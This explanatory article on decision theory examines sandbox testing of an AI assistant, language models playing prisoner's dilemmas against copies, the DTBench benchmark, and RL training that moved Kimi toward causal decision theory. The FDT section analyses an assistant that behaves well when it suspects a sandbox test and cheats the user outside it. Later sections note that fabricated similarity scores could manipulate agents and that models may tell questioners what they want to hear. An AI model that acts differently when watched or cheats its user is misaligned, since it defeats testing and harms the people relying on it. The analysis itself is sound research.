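Nearly all the responders therefore stay honest when only about a fifth of the leaders read. As in Alice's equilibrium, the cost of reading determines how many responders cheat, and the responders' payoffs determine how many leaders read. If reading cost 1 instead of 2, the share of opaque cheats would fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but the share of leaders who read would stay the same.

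The population keeps cycling around these proportions. Cheats spread when few leaders can read. Once cheats are common, reading becomes worthwhile, so leaders who can read spread in turn. In the 2012 paper, Rtischev judged that evolution was more likely to produce the blind, opaque and selfish population, because it is stable and simpler, though mindsight and transparency could still evolve.

Reading can also spread when it makes leaders worse off as a group. In the ultimatum game, a leader proposes how to split 100, and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the uniform population, leaders keep 95. In the mixed one, where only 1.1 per cent of leaders can read, transparent responders reject any offer below 95, blind leaders offer 95 to everyone, and leaders end up with 5. A reader recovers her costs by spotting the few opaque responders who would accept 5, but because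 some leaders can read, responders profit from displaying a demanding rule.

These agents show either their true rule or nothing. *Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents* acknowledges that a more general model would include responders who display a false rule. Such responders would make reading a responder's rule less valuable, and the share of honest responders in the mixed population could be much lower than 98 per cent.

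### If the simulated player follows FDT

The results on simulation games use standard equilibrium reasoning. Rtischev's model uses a similar condition, that no type could spread by earning more than the rest. Neither assumes that anyone follows FDT.

If Alice can learn about the assistant only by simulating it, Bobble faces the same choice under FDT as under CDT. Bobble writes the assistant's instructions before Alice runs them, so they cause what she sees. Under either theory, Bobble compares 25,000 with 150,000(1 − *s*), and the equilibrium is the same.

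The assistant's decision theory matters if the assistant wants Bobble to profit and decides for itself whether to cheat after it receives the money. A CDT assistant sees that taking everything will bring Bobble 150,000 instead of 25,000, so it cheats. The sandbox reveals this, and Alice walks out. If the assistant cannot tell whether it is in the sandbox, it has some causal reason to behave well in case it is. But if it expects to cooperate outside, passing the test earns Bobble only 25,000, while cheating outside would earn an extra 125,000. An FDT assistant treats its behaviour inside and outside the sandbox as one output, so it makes the same comparison Bobble would have made when writing the instructions.

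An FDT assistant need not always cooperate with Alice, even though an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Kovařík and colleagues describe Newcomb's problem as a variant of the trust game with simulation, but note that its predictor usually behaves in a fixed way, such as always simulating. Against such a predictor, the assistant earns 25,000 by cooperating and nothing by cheating. Alice, however, simulates the assistant only when doing so benefits her. If she were certain that it would cooperate, she would stop simulating it, and an FDT assistant would then have no reason to cooperate unless her certainty depended on what it was going to do.

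Alice's certainty could depend on the assistant's choice if she can work out for free how it reasons. Suppose she acts on a conclusion that is right with probability *q*, whether the assistant cooperates or cheats. Cooperating is then worth $25,000*q* to the assistant and cheating $150,000(1 − *q*), so it cooperates if *q* is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If *q* is 99 per cent, Alice and Bobble each gain $24,750 on average, which is $8,500 more for Alice than in the equilibrium with simulation and $250 less for Bobble. FDT therefore helps Alice, but only because she already has a free forecast nearly as good as the one she would have bought. If she trusts the assistant merely because FDT systems have a good reputation, she is like the predictor who goes by nationality, and the assistant will cheat her unless it thinks the reputation depends on its own choice.

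FDT alone does not solve the problem of the unpredictable robot either. If the robot cooperated 86 per cent of the time, Alice would gain $1,200 after paying for the simulation and Bob would gain $31,200, so both would prefer this to getting nothing. But once Alice has paid, Bob does better if the robot cooperates only 83 per cent of the time. An FDT robot has a reason to choose 86 per cent over 83 only if Alice's decision to pay depends on a forecast of its rate. If she could forecast the rate that precisely, she would have little need for the simulation.

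In Rtischev's trust game, an FDT responder would not always follow the honest rule. If he were opaque and the leaders' investments did not depend on his choice, he would keep everything, as opaque responders in the model do. If he were transparent, repaying would earn him 395 before the cost of transparency, while cheating would earn him 500 from each leader who could not read him and nothing from those who could. He would therefore repay only if more than 21 per cent of leaders could read him. In the mixed population 21.2 per cent can, so he would repay, but he would cheat whenever the cycle took that share below 21 per cent, while a rule-rational responder would go on repaying.

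## Language models playing against copies of themselves

Two instances of a language model can run on identical weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and read identical text, so researchers can stage something close to the twin dilemma with real players. They have also told models how similar a partner is, asked models which decision theory they favour, and trained a model on games against itself. A model might defect against its copy but still endorse FDT when asked, so researchers need separate evidence for how it plays and what it says about decision theory.

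### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Kundu and colleagues, who devised the similarity equilibrium, had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. They also told it that the other agent could see the score and was also trying to maximise only its own points. The model gave a probability for each move. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each of eleven scores.

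An earlier prompt told the model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. In their written reasoning, models interpreted this in at least three ways: as a vague resemblance, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or as the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. These interpretations can call for different choices, so the researchers reworded the prompt.

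| Model | Behaviour as the score rose from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, then fell back to zero |
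| GPT-4o | Mixed the two moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Another language model searched the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important in all the models' reasoning. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, these models, unlike the caring CDT agent that Schwarz proposed, did not cooperate out of concern for their partner.

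Several answers include a calculation. At a score of 40 per cent, Qwen calculated its payoffs as if its partner would copy its move with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. Cooperating was then worth 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, and defecting was worth 1, so Qwen defected. At 60 per cent, the same method gives 1.2 for cooperating and still 1 for defecting. In a few answers, the model calculated its payoffs as if a partner that didn't copy its move would make the opposite one. Claude Haiku used this method at a score of 80 per cent and got 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

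Under the first assumption, the score is *b*, the chance that the partner would change its choice along with the agent, and the threshold for cooperating is 0.5. Under the second, the score is *r*, the chance that the two choices match, and the threshold is 0.75. Even with the improved prompt, a score of 60 or 70 per cent therefore favours cooperation under the first assumption and defection under the second.

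At a score of 100 per cent, GPT 5.4 mini reasoned as a CDT agent does about her twin, and concluded that both players would defect. Claude Haiku gave the same argument at that score, which may be why it never cooperated there. Its peak cooperation rate of 70 per cent is imprecise because there were only ten answers at each score, but a fall from 70 per cent to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

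The models responded sensibly to most changes in the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made little difference. In two other versions, cooperators gave their partner an extra 3 or 7 points without giving up any more of their own, which lowers the threshold for *b* to 20 and 10 per cent respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10 to 30 per cent.

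Changes in wording affected the models' choices in ways that no decision theory would recommend. When the prompt described the players as 20 per cent different instead of 80 per cent similar, Gemma defected, and it cooperated only when the difference was zero. Claude Haiku defected throughout. *More at Stake* (2026) found similar instability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. The language of the prompt also affected the models' choices.

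Most of the models also did badly with two partners. In a three-player public goods game, only Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60 per cent and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped contributing altogether. The threshold in this game is still one half, because a contributor benefits from each partner who contributes, even if the other doesn't. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50 per cent, both partners contribute only a quarter of the time, but a model that required both to contribute would be too cautious.

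### Scores from benchmarks and from coin tosses

A similarity score alone does not show what it is based on, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five of the models, each time naming a source for the score. Seven of the sources were published benchmarks, on subjects ranging from expert knowledge and moral dilemmas to interest in driving a bus. An eighth was a set of decisions in the same game. The other two were random series of die rolls or coin tosses that an outside process assigned to each agent, and the score supposedly showed how closely the agents' series matched.

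The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the score's source was, but most cooperated at roughly the same rates whether the score came from the game itself, a personality test or no named source. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely treated the dice and coins as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the random series matched perfectly. People can be equally uncritical. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

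Coin tosses are no evidence that the partner's choice will vary with the model's, so a model that cooperates because of them is responding only to the word "similar".

Such a model may still be right to cooperate with a copy. If two copies of Gemini learn that their coin tosses match, both will probably cooperate and get 2 points each. Their choices are connected because both copies run the same weights on the same prompt, not because the coins match. Against a partner who ignores the match and defects, Gemini would get nothing.

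The researchers then calculated real scores and had the five models play one another. One method measured how often two models gave the same answers to a benchmark. The other had one model read the other's answers and explanations and judge how similar they were, without seeing its own answers. In this game the average payoff is always 1 plus the share of moves that are cooperative, so the published averages translate into rates of cooperation:

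| Questions behind the score | Cooperative moves, score from matching answers | Cooperative moves, score from a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Personality | 71% | 63% |
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% |

The models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, differed so much that the models almost always defected. When the models themselves scored their similarity from the same exam, they gave high scores and mostly cooperated. Emanuel Tewolde concludes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents tend to overestimate their similarity to other models.

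A defector benefits when other players overestimate their similarity to it. The highest average payoff was 1.8, which means that 80 per cent of moves were cooperative. It came from similarity scores that the models assigned after reading only each other's explanations on the personality test. One of the five players, GPT 5.4 mini, had defected at every score in the first test. If it always defected here too, the other four must have cooperated every time, including with it. If each model played one game against each of the five, itself included, GPT 5.4 mini would then average 2.6 points and each of the others 1.6.

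An accurate account of how GPT 5.4 mini chooses would then have let each of its partners defect and get 1 point per game instead of 0. GPT 5.4 mini would have got 2 points fewer per game. The cooperators would not need such an account for their games with one another, because the inflated scores already led them to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could manipulate AI agents that people actually use.

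### Shared reasoning or shared identity

A model might cooperate with a copy because it recognises itself, or because it expects the copy to reason as it does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separated these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When a partner's choices were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. Their cooperation with copies therefore came from an inference about how the partner would choose, rather than from loyalty to themselves. FDT likewise gives an agent no reason to favour a partner merely for having the same name.

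Another player's name can still influence a model that takes the name as a sign that the player reasons similarly. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment in which models playing repeated public goods games changed their contributions when told that the other player was the same model, identified by name, instead of another AI agent.

Za and colleagues also found that five to ten test scenarios per model were enough to account for about half of the variation in its choices in new scenarios, and up to 70 per cent in the best case. A partner could therefore learn a good deal about a model from a short trial. But the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, so a forecast for one family may not apply to another.

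*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have no similarity score and instead infer similarity from behaviour. The agents run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In one version, an agent sees the full history of its games with its partner. In another, it sees how it and its partner each played against the same third parties.

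When these agents planned as well as they could, they consistently settled on cooperation in simple social dilemmas where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain this using the model of embedded agents in their 2025 paper, in which agents treat their own decisions as evidence about what similar partners will do.

Agents that have played each other before may cooperate because they have learned to return cooperation or to expect a reward for it, rather than because of their similarity. Records of play against third parties are better evidence for the role of similarity, since the two agents have no dealings with each other to repay. A full record can also show how a partner treats someone who cooperates, which a single percentage score can't. Kundu and colleagues withheld such records so that their models could respond only to the score.

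### Which theory do capable models endorse?

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and four colleagues published a benchmark, now known as DTBench, of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions test knowledge, such as what CDT recommends in a given case. Others ask what the model itself would do, or which theory it agrees with more. The models that did best on the knowledge questions tended to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's.

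A later comparison by the benchmark's makers found that the strength of this relationship varies by developer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the preference rises exactly linearly with the knowledge score, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

| Models compared | Correlation between knowledge and preferring EDT's answers to CDT's |
|---|---|
| All developers | 0.80 |
| All except Anthropic | 0.78 |
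| Anthropic | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.55 |

Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the preference just as well as knowledge does, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's models. Nobody has established the cause. Anthropic's newer models are better at decision theory, but their training also differs in other ways. It may include more text from LessWrong, where alternatives to CDT are popular, or more practice at working with other agents.

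Oesterheld and his colleagues tested whether all the models share a leaning towards EDT, with weaker ones answering more randomly only because they misunderstand the questions. When they controlled for how well each model understood the particular scenario, its general ability still predicted its preference, so misunderstanding is not the full explanation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reproduces the correlation. It also reports that the company's models scored higher on knowledge and agreed more with EDT when they spent more computation on each question. Thinking for longer does not change a model's training data, so differences in data between models cannot fully explain the pattern. Longer reasoning may still let a model use more of what it has read.

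DTBench scores answers only by whether they fit EDT or CDT, and FDT usually agrees with EDT on its questions. According to a comment on the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the benchmark has very few problems like the smoking lesion because defenders of EDT deny that their theory recommends refraining from smoking in realistic versions. EDT and FDT disagree on a few cases in the benchmark, like Parfit's hitchhiker and the letter about termites.

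Mythos 5's written reasoning suggests that it leans towards FDT. In 102 transcripts, it explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT recommended the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. These counts rely on the model's own account of what FDT recommends, because Anthropic had no expert labels to check it against.

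One of the 12 was a version of the termite letter in which a company can pay $100 million on receiving a letter or risk a scandal costing $150 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as CDT and FDT recommend. But in its reasoning, it identified the puzzle as one from Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they favour refusing, and named the expected answer, so it could have reached that answer by remembering the paper.

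Models' familiarity with the classic puzzles is also a problem. The title of *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post about models from early 2026, reports that they take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. ("Thirder" refers to a puzzle about probability.) FDT recommends both choices, but so do many of the texts that models learn from. The answers are also only stated views about imaginary cases, and do not show how a model would act if money or health depended on its choice.

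### Training Kimi against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers changed how Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, plays and then asked for its views. They trained it on 32 prompts using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many responses and training makes those with higher grades more likely. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair can hold their prices or slash them. In another, each player writes a haiku, and a checker looks for a river in each poem. Every prompt said that the other player was another instance of the same model with the same weights.

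In the basic version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 runs and graded each one by the average number of points its move would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced each run by the difference between its grade and the group's average.

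Suppose 12 of the 16 runs cooperate. A cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so its grade is (11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15, or 0.47. A defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so its grade is (12 × 2)/15, or 1.60. The group's average is 0.75. Training therefore makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. The same thing happens with any other mixture:

| Runs that cooperate | Grade of a cooperator | Grade of a defector | Group average |
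|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A defector's grade is always 17/15, or about 1.13, higher than a cooperator's. The defector saves the 1 point that cooperating costs. It also gains 2/15 because no run plays against itself, so a defector faces one more cooperator than a cooperator does. If all 16 runs cooperate, they all get the average grade, and training does not reinforce cooperation. Once one run defects, training reinforces defection. Although each training step rewards the runs with the higher grades, the group's average grade falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads.

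This grading compares runs while holding the others' moves fixed, which is how CDT evaluates an act. A defector gets the higher grade whether or not the average is subtracted, and the subtraction mainly reduces random noise in training. The post cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that a broad class of reinforcement learners can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT in settings like this.

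One reader compared the falling average to brain damage. The experimenters replied that the trained model does better than the original against any fixed opponent, which is the method's purpose. If each player instead received both players' combined points, cooperating would raise that total by 1 whatever the other player did, so training would favour cooperation. Developers probably use such shared rewards when they train teams of agents.

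After 70 training steps, the experimenters asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. Its other answers had mostly favoured FDT, UDT and similar theories. On DTBench, 24 of its answers changed from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and 7 involved predictors, so the effect extended beyond the games Kimi had practised.

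Training also changed the model's answer to whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. It answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Mentioning the forum was enough to bring back the argument for cooperating, so it is hard to say that training replaced one settled belief with another.

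The experimenters designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they doubt that companies train their models on anything this close to a twin dilemma. They do not know how large the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents, where the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker.

### Would FDT also have defected?

A reader who generally prefers FDT commented that FDT should probably recommend defecting in this set-up. Another reader agreed, and contrasted the experiment with training that would change both copies in the same way. Neither gave a full argument, but the grading scheme suggests one.

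Suppose each of 16 runs aims only to maximize its grade relative to the group, because that determines how training changes the model. If all 16 choose alike, each has a relative grade of zero whether they cooperate or defect, so an FDT agent gains nothing by making them all cooperate. If some choose differently for reasons unrelated to the agent's decision, it gets a higher relative grade by defecting than by cooperating. FDT would then recommend defecting, even though the players are copies.

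The prompts described a different game, in which the players receive points. An FDT agent who believed this description would consider how closely her copy's move depends on hers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same weights and prompt can make different moves. Let *p* be the probability that the model cooperates on a given prompt.

An EDT agent who knows *p* learns nothing about her copy from her own move, so she defects. If she considers every value of *p* equally likely, her move is some evidence of the copy's move. The copy cooperates with probability two-thirds if she cooperates and one-third if she defects. That makes *b* one-third, below the basic game's threshold of one half, so she still defects.

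An FDT agent can treat *p*, the probability of cooperating, as the output of her decision function, because both copies have the same *p*. Each copy's average payoff in the basic game is then *p*, so she sets it to 1 and always cooperates. In some of the prompts, however, a lone defector gets 10 instead of 2. The average payoff there is 9*p* − 8*p*², which is highest when *p* is 9/16, or about 56 per cent. Copies who cooperate at that rate average 2.53 points, compared with 1 for copies who always cooperate. Even an FDT agent playing for points should therefore defect about 44 per cent of the time on those prompts.

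So Kimi could have learned some of its defection without departing from FDT, but its stated views still moved towards CDT. The first reader thought this made sense, because CDT gives the simpler argument for defecting and people generally associate it with defection in prisoner's dilemmas.

### Do the models' views count as evidence?

If models that reason better on questions with known answers also converge on an answer to a disputed one, their agreement could be some evidence about it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their favourite theory all 100 times they were asked. But repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions, and models from different companies learn from many of the same texts. A reader of the post also suspected that models say what they expect the questioner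 to want to hear, since anyone who asks about such an obscure theory probably favours it.

Kimi's change of view is a further reason for caution, because it came from grades for its moves and not from any new argument. Afterwards Kimi still answered just under 90 per cent of DTBench's knowledge questions correctly, so its preference followed the rewards even though it could still identify what each theory recommends. Different rewards might have moved it the other way. This does not count against CDT either, since people can also come to hold a true belief for a poor reason.

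The payoffs in these games do not settle the question either, because causal decision theorists already accept that copies who cooperate earn more than copies who defect. If a model produced a new argument about what an agent should suppose when she considers an act, people could assess it on its merits, regardless of the training that led the model to write it.

The experiments are more useful for finding out what depends on what, which has to be established before FDT can recommend anything. All copies of Kimi use the same weights, so training changed their choices together. A similarity score based on coin tosses is no reason to expect the choices of two different models to change together.
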